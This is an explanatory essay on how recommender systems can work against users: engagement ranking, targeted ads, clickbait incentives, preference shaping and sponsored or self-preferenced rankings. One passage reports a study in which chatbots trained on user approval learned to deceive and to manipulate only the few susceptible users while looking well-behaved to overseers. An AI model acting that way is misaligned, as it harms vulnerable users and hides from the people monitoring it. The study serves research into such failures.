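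*Ranking by engagement* (2023) describes experiments in which platforms gave real users either a feed ranked by predicted engagement or a chronological one. Users with the ranked feeds consistently spent more time on the platform and were substantially more likely to remain active in the long run. This is good evidence that the order of a feed affects behaviour enough to matter to deployers.

The experiments are weaker evidence about how order affects users' choices than about whether it does. Ranked feeds may save people from scrolling past dull posts, which would be trading, or they may show people the hardest posts to resist first, which would be nudging. Both would raise retention and time spent. The experiments also compare complete orderings, so they can't measure how much an individual post gains from its position. To measure that, a platform would have to show the same post in different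 slots to users chosen at random.

Layout can also work against users, and designers often call interfaces that do this "dark patterns". The term covers several of the methods above. A countdown timer that restarts when the page reloads is deceptive, because it gives the user a false belief about the deadline. A bright "accept" button next to a pale grey "decline" is a nudge, and a subscription that users can start online but cancel only by post is coercive. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because a truthful label would deal with the timer but would not make the subscription easier to cancel.

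### Adverts matched to personality

Recommenders can also tailor their nudges to individuals. In the best-known field test, *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook. The campaigns reached over 3.5 million people according to the abstract, though the figures for the three add up to about 3.7 million.

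Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages they had liked but not by personality, so Matz and colleagues used a database that linked the likes of millions of users to their scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire. They picked the pages whose fans had the highest and lowest average scores on a trait. For example, fans of the science-fiction series "Stargate" tended to be introverted, while fans of "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

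In the first campaign, a beauty retailer showed women adverts written for extraverts or for introverts. Some presumed extraverts and some presumed introverts saw adverts that matched their personality, and the rest saw mismatched ones. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases. Those who saw matching adverts were 1.54 times as likely to buy, but no more likely to click.

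The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people who scored high or low on openness to experience, which is how much someone prefers novelty to convention. Matching the advert to a person's openness raised clicks by 38% and installations by 31%. But only the less open group was significantly more likely to install the app after a matching advert. The more open group was slightly less likely to install it after a matching advert, though that difference could easily be chance.

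The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to a largely introverted audience. The company's usual advert promised intense action, while the new one began, "Phew! Hard day?" The new advert got about 30% more clicks and 15% more installations. The campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from better writing, although Matz and colleagues offer further analysis to show that better writing doesn't explain all of it.

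The abstract reports up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases, but these figures come from different campaigns, and the campaign that increased purchases showed no effect on clicks. Purchases were also rare, at about 15 for every 100,000 women reached with matching adverts and about 10 with mismatched ones. The retailer still gained from matching, spending about £8 on advertising per sale, compared with between £10 and £16 for mismatched adverts. Nobody measured whether the buyers were glad of their purchases, so the experiment shows that the deployer gained but not whether users did.

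*Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018) raises the more serious objection that Facebook had not assigned people to adverts at random. One person could see both versions, and the platform showed each advert to the people it expected to respond. A difference in sales could therefore be due to who saw each advert rather than how it was worded.

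This kind of delivery can reverse a result. In an invented example, advert P persuades 5% of keen shoppers and 1% of casual ones, while advert Q persuades 4% and 0.5%, so P is better with both groups. If keen shoppers make up 20% of the people who see P and 60% of those who see Q, P persuades 1.8% of its viewers overall and Q persuades 2.6%, so an advertiser who saw only the totals would choose Q, the worse advert.

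In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that delivery algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but thought it extremely unlikely that the algorithms explained a consistent pattern across several studies with different methods. The first campaign gives them some support, because each advert did better in the group it was written for. If Facebook had simply sent one advert to better customers, that advert should have done better in both groups. Facebook may still have found keener buyers for an advert within the matching group. Among women who clicked, 4.6% bought something after a matching advert and 3.0% after a mismatched one. Either the wording still affected them on the retailer's site, or the matching adverts attracted clicks from women who were more ready to buy.

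The reply also encouraged other researchers to repeat the work with new Facebook tools for unbiased comparisons of adverts. Such tools have not solved the problem. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains that platforms randomise which users are eligible for each advert, then show it to the eligible users most likely to respond. In the paper's example, a landscaper tests an advert about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. The water advert may win because the platform showed it to nature lovers, who would have liked anything from that business. Platforms have little incentive to switch off this selection during a test, because they would lose money.

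The 2017 study therefore makes it plausible that matching an advert to personality increases sales, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Later experiments avoid the delivery problem by showing people the adverts directly, but they measure ratings instead of purchases. In one test in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants judged iPhone adverts that a language model had written for different personalities. After reading the extraverted advert, participants said they would pay the equivalent of $33 more for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion. The figure for openness was $19, but it was not statistically significant. The phone was the same throughout, so the wording alone seems to have changed how much people said they would pay.

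*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that matched political adverts kept a persuasive advantage even when people were told about the matching, so the adverts don't work only because people are unaware of it. One would expect this of a nudge. Correcting a lie removes the false belief it depends on, but people can know why an advert appeals to them and still find it appealing.

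### Nudges and autonomy

Thaler and Sunstein answer the complaint that nudges are manipulative by arguing that nobody can present options without arranging them. Some item has to come first in a list, and a checkbox has to start either ticked or empty. Burr and colleagues accept this and think recommenders also can't avoid nudging users in some way.

But the argument shows only that the shop must put some laptop first. The shop doesn't have to choose C, since it could order the list by price, at random or by whatever the user says matters to her. A deployer chooses an order for a reason, and it is fair to ask what the reason was. Recommenders also influence users in ways that go well beyond what is unavoidable. A government that sets a default for pension savings picks one for everybody, whereas a recommender can learn which kind of nudge works best on each person and use it on that person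 again.

Philosophers disagree about how such nudges affect autonomy, the ability to govern one's own behaviour. Some hold that a person is autonomous when her choices come from desires she endorses on reflection. Nudges are suspect on this view because they tend to work before reflection starts. Others hold that autonomy depends on the opportunities she really has, given her social and material circumstances, which makes coercion a more obvious threat than nudging. Both views are compatible with some nudges, such as a reminder to compare battery life, which prompts reflection and may bring up an option she had missed.

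Burr and colleagues therefore ask whether a nudge increases or reduces the user's autonomy and, separately, whether it increases or reduces her utility. The answers can combine in four ways, and the Reels viewer who meant to stop at eleven could experience any of them.

If she sets her own reminder for eleven and it helps her stop, she gains both control and sleep. If Meta stopped the feed at eleven for everyone by default, she might sleep better, but Meta would have made the decision for her. She might also turn off all recommendations and search for woodworking clips herself, which would give her more control but perhaps a duller evening. If the next clip starts before she has decided whether to watch it, she can lose both control and sleep.

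Burr and colleagues illustrate the worst combination with "a coercive or deceptive nudge", which is odd because they define nudging as influence without coercion or deception. They could have used the autoplaying clip without making an exception to their definition, since it misstates nothing and the user can close the app at any moment.

Making an option less likely does not always reduce autonomy. The reminder she set herself makes another hour of clips less likely, but judged by her considered preference, it supports her autonomy because it carries out her own plan. The default stop at eleven is harder to defend because it assumes that she has such a plan. Sunstein replies that some people prefer not to choose, and a good default serves them. This defense is strongest when the default is easy to change and whoever sets it has no stake in the result, but a deployer usually has a stake.

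Some researchers prefer "boosts", which try to improve people's judgement instead of working around it. In an experiment in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, participants answered eight questions about how outgoing they were and then saw how they compared with 100 random people. The idea is that someone who knows she is unusually extraverted is more likely to recognise an advert written for extraverts on any site.

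## What a system trained on clicks learns about its users

In the laptop shop, the conflict came from the commissions. But a recommender can also work against its users when its deployer only wants to please them, because the system has to infer what people want from what they do. The Reels viewer who meant to stop at eleven kept watching until twenty past midnight. Her log shows eighty minutes of finished clips, and it would look the same whether she was enjoying herself or too tired to put the phone down. A system trained on that log will correctly predict that she finishes such clips late at night and will show her more of them.

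### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem and compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, thinking that the guest loves them, but she may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

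The model divides the user into two decision makers. Her impulsive self reacts to whatever is in front of her. Her deliberate self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. If a clip appeals to the impulsive self, she moves on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe what happens:

- p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", is the probability that a clip hooks the impulsive self.
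- q, the "span", is the probability after each clip that the deliberate self still wants more.
- v is the average value of a clip to the deliberate self while she is still interested.
- W is what she could have gained by spending the same time on something else.

A session has two phases. At first the deliberate self is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) clips on average, and each of them leaves her better off by v − W. Then she has had enough, but she can't leave until a clip fails to hook her. This takes another p/(1 − p) clips on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases together gives

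User's expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The table shows what happens as clips become more moreish and nothing else changes. It uses invented values of 3 for v, 1 for W and 0.9 for q.

| Moreishness (p) | Clips watched per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
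| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row a visit would leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. A platform that tested small changes and kept those that lengthened sessions would move down the table one row at a time. Its figures would improve at every step until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit. Here that setting is a p of about 0.952, where she watches 30 clips.

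The platform can't detect the problem from session length alone, because better content also lengthens sessions. Sessions of 19 clips could come from a p of 0.9, in which case each session is worth 11 to her. They could also come from clips that never hook her but hold her real interest for longer, with a q of about 0.947, in which case each session is worth 38.

Moreishness can sometimes benefit her. Suppose the more moreish clips are also more enjoyable, so that v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. She is then best off at a p of about 0.68, with sessions of about 12 clips worth 24.7 to her. Up to that point, longer sessions mean a happier user. But sessions are longest at a p of about 0.97, where she watches about 40 clips and again gains nothing.

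The main result holds for any range of content the platform might choose from. If the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best content available, then either it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can arise even for a user with no impulsive self. Suppose she wants to fix a leaking pipe, and each video takes up time worth 1 to her. A guide that takes two videos on average, worth 3 each, gives her a net value of 4. A rambling series that takes ten, worth 1.2 each, gives her 2. A platform that maximises viewing would recommend the series.

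Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. For example, if p is never above 0.1, every value is within 0.1 of 3, and the best sessions last 10 clips, the user loses at most about 2.3 out of a possible 20 or so. Whether engagement is a good proxy for benefit therefore depends on the content, which a platform could investigate by surveying people after their sessions. The longest sessions tend to be the more valuable ones if p is lower than q, and the worse ones if p is higher.

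In the model, a feature such as a break reminder is in effect a clip with no value that hooks nobody. In the row where p is 0.95, replacing one clip in ten with a reminder cuts the average session from 29 items to 17 and raises its value to the user from 1 to 13. The same reminders would mostly waste the user's time in a feed with no moreish clips.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model makes generous assumptions about both the platform and the user. The platform wants to maximise the user's benefit and goes wrong only by treating engagement as a measure of it. The user accurately predicts what a visit will be worth to her, so she quits once visits stop being worthwhile. A user who underestimated how long she would stay might keep coming back even though visits left her worse off.

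### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomised experiment to estimate how common this kind of overuse is. About 2,000 American adults let the researchers track their phone use. Some participants received a tool to limit their future use of each app, and they were not paid to use it. A person who always stopped when she wanted to would not need such a limit, but participants with the tool used social media about 16% less than those without it.

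Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. They also found that people were partly unaware of these problems, which casts doubt on Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that users accurately predict their own behavior.

Heavy overuse doesn't imply that people would be better off without the app. If 31% of the clips in the invented example came after the viewer had had enough, p would be about 0.82, and a session would still be worth about 15.5 to her out of a possible 20. The 31% figure is less certain than the 16% figure because it depends on the economic model as well as the experiment. The experiment measured use of whole apps, including reading messages from friends, so it can't show how much of the overuse is due to ranking.

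### When creators compete for clicks

So far we have treated the stock of content as fixed, but creators notice what a ranking rewards and change what they make. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game. Each creator decides how much to invest in quality, which users like, and in "gaming tricks" such as sensational headlines, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks require less investment for the same increase. A user accepts any item at least as good for her as her outside option, and the platform recommends whichever of these items has the highest engagement score.

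They prove that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations, once creators have settled on strategies that none of them would gain by changing. As a simple example that fits their assumptions, suppose a clip made with no effort is worth 1 more to the user than what she would do instead. Each unit of quality adds 1 to that value and each trick subtracts 1, but either one adds 1 to the engagement score. Adding tricks takes creators no effort, but they do it only if they gain from it.

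A clip with 4 units of quality and no tricks is worth 5 to the user and scores 4. A rival clip with the same quality and 5 tricks scores 9. Its value to the user is 0, which is just enough for her to accept it. Every creator who hopes to be recommended therefore adds tricks until the user is almost ready to leave, and she gains nothing, however high the clip's quality. If the platform chose at random, neither quality nor tricks would help a creator, so everyone would make the basic clip and the user would gain 1.

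The result depends on conditions that may not hold on a given platform. If the basic clip were worth no more than her outside option, random recommendations would also give her no benefit. If tricks took more effort to make, creators would add fewer and leave her some of the benefit. In the random baseline, the platform chooses only among items that the user would accept, so a truly random feed would be much worse on a site full of spam.

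Three other results in the paper are counterintuitive. Quality and tricks tend to appear together, because users tolerate more tricks in a better clip, and Immorlica and colleagues found the same pattern in data from Twitter. Making tricks harder to produce can lower the average quality of what people consume, because creators improve quality partly so that users will tolerate tricks, and they do less of this when tricks benefit them less. Ranking by engagement can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, so a deployer that cared only about engagement might still prefer to rank by quality if it could measure quality.

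The model underestimates the harm of clickbait in one respect. Its users can tell before they consume an item whether it is worth their time, so they never do worse than their outside option. Real readers can't tell this from a misleading headline, so they can end up worse off for having clicked.

Some evidence suggests that poorer material gets more engagement. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than 10 million posts on seven social media platforms. When the same person shared news from both better and worse sources, the posts with worse sources drew more engagement. Without comparing posts by the same person, the difference could arise because people who share worse sources have more followers. The finding supports the clickbait model only indirectly, because the quality of a news source isn't the same as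 effort or value to the reader.

### Asking Twitter users about their tweets

The most direct way to test whether engagement ranking gives people what they want is to ask them about its choices. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

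On average, the ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the recent ones. If anger scores followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the recent tweets. Ranked political tweets were 0.75 standard deviations angrier. Readers felt angrier too, by 0.27 standard deviations overall, and they felt worse about their political opponents. They also felt sadder, more anxious and slightly happier. The researchers had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since platforms test their algorithms on whether users come back.

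Milli and colleagues found that users rated tweets ranked by engagement slightly higher overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. Users clearly preferred the recent tweets only when the tweets were political, by 0.18 standard deviations. The study therefore shows engagement ranking serving users badly on politics, but not in general. Politics is where one would expect people to react strongly to things they would rather not see.

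This design separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow better than earlier studies did, but not completely. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and people who tweet learn to write the kinds of tweets it promotes. Both effects would make the recent tweets more like the ranked ones, so the ranking's true influence may be larger than the measured difference. But participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and they may have stopped thinking carefully while answering questions about twenty tweets in a row.

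### Values and replies on X

A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X's feed with what its users say they value in life. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, who filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed. To work out which values the For You feed amplified, the researchers looked at which of those posts it was more likely to show.

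They compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in that person's feed, using a correlation that runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The algorithm's selection from those posts had a slightly negative correlation with their values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive, so the evidence of a mismatch is firm only for Democrats. Participants from both parties thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did.

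To find out why, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did on X over the next 24 hours. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.07. The weights X released in 2023 counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like, so a user who argued with a few posts could have caused the system to show her more like them.

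This explanation is plausible, but the researchers say it still needs to be tested with an experiment. They recorded only 961 usable likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. A rival explanation is that the ranking learns from everybody's behaviour. The posts that drew the most engagement across the platform matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so a Democrat's feed could drift away from her values even if she never replied to anything.

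Press coverage went further than the paper. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the study suggest the opposite. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) calls the amplified posts "ragebait", although the study measured the values that posts expressed, not the anger they provoked. However, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote on X that the system's reply predictions had been the biggest cause of ragebait, and that a change in July 2026 favouring replies to friends had cut it by an order of magnitude. The figure is his own, but the change means the study may describe a feed that no longer exists.

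In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people set sliders for the values they wanted in their feeds, then compared the resulting order of posts with the order by engagement. The average correlation was 0.06, which means that the two rankings agreed about which of two posts should come first only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For some people the rankings agreed quite well, while for others they were closer to opposites.

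These studies compare feeds without changing what people see over time, but two experiments did change it. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week trial with 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers randomly assigned people to a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed or one designed to show more diverse content. Both alternatives exposed people to less contentious material than the engagement feed did, and people still had a positive experience of the platform.

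The other experiment shows why a deployer might hesitate to switch. The Decoder reports that researchers used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. People with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked slightly fewer posts. More hostile feeds were associated with more anger and sadness. A company that judged the two feeds by time spent would therefore have kept the more hostile one.

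### When the system changes the user

What people watch affects what they believe and what they want to watch next, although the discussion so far has treated their wants as fixed. A feed full of burglary clips may convince someone that burglary is common in her area and lead her to click on more of them. The system can therefore raise its reward by making users easier to please or provoke, as well as by getting better at finding what they already want.

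Suppose a feed can show the woodworking fan either woodworking clips or filmed quarrels between neighbours. At the start, she has a 60% chance of finishing a woodworking clip and a 50% chance of finishing a quarrel. Her chance of finishing a woodworking clip stays the same, but each quarrel she sees raises her chance of finishing the next one by 2 percentage points, up to 90%. The deployer earns 1 for each clip she finishes.

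A system that maximizes only its reward on the next clip will show woodworking and earn 0.6 each time, or 60 over a hundred clips. A system that maximizes its total reward over the hundred clips does better by showing quarrels. It earns less at first, but its total catches up by the eleventh clip and reaches 85.8 by the hundredth. Maximizing reward over a longer period would have led the laptop shop to treat its customers better, but here it gives the system an incentive to change its user's tastes.

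A system doesn't need to plan ahead to change what a user likes. If it shows her a few quarrels now and then, it will record that she finishes more of them than she used to. It then updates its predictions and shows her more, which makes her even more likely to finish them. The log would look the same if she had always liked quarrels and the system were gradually learning this.

Changing someone's tastes isn't wrong in itself. A user with no interest in woodworking may take it up after a recommender shows her a clip, and she may be grateful. But it can be hard to decide whose judgement counts. Someone who has come to love quarrels might endorse her new taste on reflection, though her earlier self would have been dismayed. Considered preference, the standard used here for the user's interests, gives no clear answer when the preference itself has changed. One partial test is whether the user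 would approve if she knew how the change had come about. She might well accept that a feed taught her to like woodworking, but she would probably be less happy to learn that it had made her suspicious of her neighbours because suspicious people watch more clips.

Training on user feedback can also teach a system which people to treat differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, and used user approval, such as a thumbs-up, as the reward. Other language models simulated the users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings.

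The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In the therapy setting, for instance, they learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who responded well to encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows why so small a group is enough. Suppose an honest answer earns approval from 70% of users, susceptible or not, while a manipulative answer earns it from 95% of the susceptible 2% but only 20% of the rest. Manipulating everybody would cut the average approval rate to 21.5%. Manipulating only the susceptible users would raise it from 70% to 70.5%. Among those users, however, approval would rise by 25 percentage points, which is a strong signal for training to reinforce. A company watching the average would see a half-point improvement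 and have no reason to investigate.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent this with further safety training and a second language model that filtered out bad responses during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the chatbots sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can find and exploit users' weaknesses when they exist, but not how many real people have them, because the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward manipulation. Real users might notice, complain or leave, and a deployed chatbot's training usually combines many signals besides user approval.

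Studies of people support only part of this account. Allcott and colleagues paid some participants to use social media less for a few weeks, and those participants kept using it less after the payments stopped. This suggests that use builds habits, so a recommender that keeps someone watching today probably also makes her want to watch more tomorrow. Evidence about beliefs is more mixed. In *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Dolan (2026) reports on an experiment in which switching on the algorithmic feed changed people's political views and switching it off didn't change them back. But Guess and colleagues (2023, discussed by Milli and colleagues) found that the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on how people felt about the opposing party over periods of up to three months.

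None of this research on people shows a recommender changing its users because the change raised its reward. Showing that would require running two systems with different rewards for long enough to alter people's tastes, and comparing those tastes using a measure that doesn't rely on clicks. Outsiders can rarely run such a test, and a platform that ran one might not want to publish the results.

### Are choices the best evidence after all?

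Many economists would object to this approach. They generally trust what people do over what they say, because people give up nothing by answering a survey. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour, and that people may give the answers they think researchers want. A user might say in a survey that she wants more science and fewer quarrels because she would like to be the sort of person who does. But she opens the app every evening knowing how the previous evening went, and these economists would argue that she could delete it if she minded as much as she claims.

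On this view, anyone who says that her clicks don't reflect her interests is replacing her judgement with someone else's, probably that of a company, a regulator or a researcher with opinions about how people should spend their evenings. Kleinberg and colleagues are open to this objection because they stipulate that the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones. One could equally say that the woman's real preferences are the ones she acts on when she enjoys clips at midnight, and that she was being too strict with herself when she planned an early night.

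The best reply to the argument that choices reveal preferences is that setting a limit on one's use is also a choice. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people set limits without being paid to. Behaviour therefore gives conflicting evidence about what users want. If a woman chooses the next clip at midnight but sets a limit at noon to prevent it, the principle gives no way to tell which choice reflects her preference.

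Engagement ranking has a similar problem, because its designers must decide how much weight to give each kind of choice users make, including liking posts, replying to them, following or blocking people, and changing settings. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, likes and reposts agreed fairly well with what people said they valued, but replies did not. An engineer who wanted to respect users' choices would still have to decide how much an angry reply should count.

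The charge of paternalism is strongest against a platform that decides what is good for people, and much weaker against one that asks them or offers a limit they can remove. A party host who asks a guest whether she'd like the chips moved isn't taking the liberty he would take by moving them without a word. And if a recommender has helped to form a user's taste, her later clicks can't show that forming it was in her interest, because the recommender helped to produce those clicks.

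These replies weaken the case for trusting clicks, but they don't make survey answers trustworthy. Milli and colleagues also selected the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by political opponents, and hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's selection. Someone who favours stated preferences in the hope of calmer politics may find that people ask for more agreement, and refusing them would be paternalism too. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them from the engagement ranking, so a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from opponents that people were happy to read.

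Survey answers can also mix up different questions, such as what an ideal feed would carry and what a person wants to read at a given moment. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults clearly distinguished between content that attracts engagement and content that an ideal feed should prioritise. They thought about the feed as a whole, weighing trustworthiness against relevance and looking for a balance of perspectives. This is good evidence that people don't think their clicks fully reflect what matters. But a person can believe that an ideal feed would carry more local news and still not want to read it before bed.

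How well a choice shows what a person wants therefore depends on how she made it. Someone who reads two reviews and then pays to rent a film gives fairly good evidence that she wants to see it, since she knew what she was choosing and could easily have kept her money. Watching a clip to the end after it autoplays at midnight is much weaker evidence, but a log of completed views records both in the same way.

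## Recommendations that someone else pays for

A deployer can know exactly what a user wants and still rank something else first because a third party pays it to. This is a sponsored recommendation, and the payment may be an advertising fee or a commission on a sale. A shop that ranks its own brands against other companies' has much the same incentive, since it keeps the margin on whatever it sells.

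### What a payment does to the ranking

Suppose a runner searches a shopping site for headphones. The site gives pair A a relevance score of 0.9 for her and pair B a score of 0.6. The maker of A pays the site 1 for each sale, and the maker of B pays 4. A simple ranking that counts both things is

Score = relevance + w × payment

where w is the weight that the site puts on money. B overtakes A once w exceeds the gap in relevance divided by the gap in payment, which is 0.3 / 3, or 0.1. With a weight of 0.05, A scores 0.95 and B 0.80. With a weight of 0.2, A scores 1.1 and B 1.4.

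Payments matter most among close substitutes, where a small sum can reverse the order and the user loses little. But a large enough payment can move almost any product up the ranking. At a weight of 0.1, a pair with a relevance of only 0.1 would overtake A if its maker paid more than 9.

The payment term depends on the kind of deal. In an advert auction where advertisers pay per click, the site multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click. A $2.00 bid with a 1% chance of a click is worth 2 cents to the site each time the advert appears, so it loses to a $0.50 bid with a 5% chance, which is worth 2.5 cents. This protects users to some extent, because an advert that nobody wants to click earns nothing. With a commission, the site uses the chance of a sale instead, as in the laptop shop.

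When a shop sells its own goods, the payment term includes its margin on them. If the shop earns a fee of 3 on pair A and a margin of 9 on its own pair B, B overtakes A at a weight of 0.05, half the weight needed before. Treating every unit of profit alike is enough to produce this result, without a rule that favours the shop's own brand.

### Sending users past what they came for

A deployer can also earn money by making people look at more options than they need to. Hagiu and Jullien (2011), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, modelled an intermediary that guides consumers to stores, and identified two motives for sending them to a less suitable store first.

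One reason a site might steer consumers away from their preferred store is that diverted consumers make more visits. Suppose a site lists two stores, earns 1 for each visit to a store, and has 100 users. If it sends everyone straight to the store they would like best, it earns 100. If it sends them to the other store first, perhaps 20 people stop using the site, while 50 of the remaining 80 go on to visit their preferred store as well. The site then earns 130. The 20 who left lose the service, the 50 lose time, and the other 30 settle for their second choice or give up. But if 40 people left and only 30 of the remaining 60 went on to their preferred store, the site would earn 90, less than it earns without diversion.

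The other motive is to influence what the stores do, such as what prices they set. For example, a store whose visitors all came for its products can charge a high price. If the site also sends it people who are less keen, the store may earn more by charging less. Users then lose time but may save money, so diversion isn't always bad for them overall. Hagiu and Jullien found that diversion can persist even when the intermediary can use a much wider range of contracts.

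### Commissions to advisers

A chatbot that suggests products is more like a human adviser, such as a mortgage broker, than a list of search results. Economists have studied how commissions affect human advice, and the basic effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose exactly one of two financial products suits a client, and her adviser thinks A is the right one with probability p. He earns a commission of 1 on A and 4 on B, and an unsuitable sale costs him 10 in complaints and lost reputation. His expected payoff is 1 − 10(1 − p) from recommending A and 4 − 10p from recommending B, so he recommends A only if p is above 0.65. When p is between 0.5 and 0.65, he sells her B even though A is more likely to suit her.

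If the commissions were equal, the threshold would be 0.5, whatever their size. The penalty for bad advice matters as much as the difference in commissions. If the penalty for an unsuitable sale were less than 3, the adviser would recommend B even when he was certain that A was right.

Inderst and Ottaviani's *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012) compares clients who take advisers' commissions into account with clients who don't. When clients naively believe that the advice is unbiased, sellers can charge high prices and pass some of the money to advisers as high commissions, so clients pay for the advice that misleads them. Commissions can help wary clients by giving advisers a reason to find out which product fits. Disclosure can therefore protect naive clients, while banning or capping commissions may leave advisers with less reason to learn about clients' needs. Inderst and Ottaviani's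 second 2012 paper, *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, shows that disclosure rules can also have harmful unintended effects.

Users stand to lose most when sellers pay the adviser different amounts, when the adviser loses little by giving bad advice, and when users trust the advice without questioning it. All three conditions can easily hold for a chatbot deployer. It may lose a customer over a bad recommendation, but only if the customer notices that the recommendation was bad.

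### A large shop's own products

Amazon sells its own brands alongside those of other companies. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record what shoppers saw. Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar observable characteristics. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products received.

Shoppers may like those brands for reasons that the data leave out, such as trust in Amazon's returns policy, so a higher rank doesn't prove favouritism. Chen and Tsai (2024), in *Steering via Algorithmic Recommendations*, addressed this by following the same product as its seller changed, which rules out differences between products as an explanation. When Amazon ran out of stock, other sellers took over the listing. The product was about 8 percentage points more likely to appear under "Frequently Bought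 Together" when Amazon was selling it.

Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-Preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, found that Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places higher than comparable products until the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" in September 2023, which brought it under stricter rules. The advantage then fell to about 20 places, while other major brands kept their positions. Amazon's products are unlikely to have become so much less appealing in a few months, so Amazon probably chose to give its brands at least part of the earlier advantage.

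A recommender that favours its deployer does not necessarily harm users. Lee and Musolff (2021), in *Entry into Two-Sided Markets Shaped by Platform-Guided Search*, studied which seller's offer Amazon recommends when several sell the same item. The recommendations favoured Amazon, but shoppers also preferred to buy from Amazon, so the bias made them better off at the prices of the time. The bias would have hurt shoppers if it had led Amazon to raise its prices enough, but Lee and Musolff found no evidence of harm to consumers.

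Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay later ran a field experiment, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, in which they hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers, who mostly bought similar products from other brands instead. If the alternatives are that close, a ranking that favours Amazon's version does buyers little harm. It can still hurt rival sellers a lot, and if they stopped selling, users could be worse off later, an effect that a short experiment can't detect.

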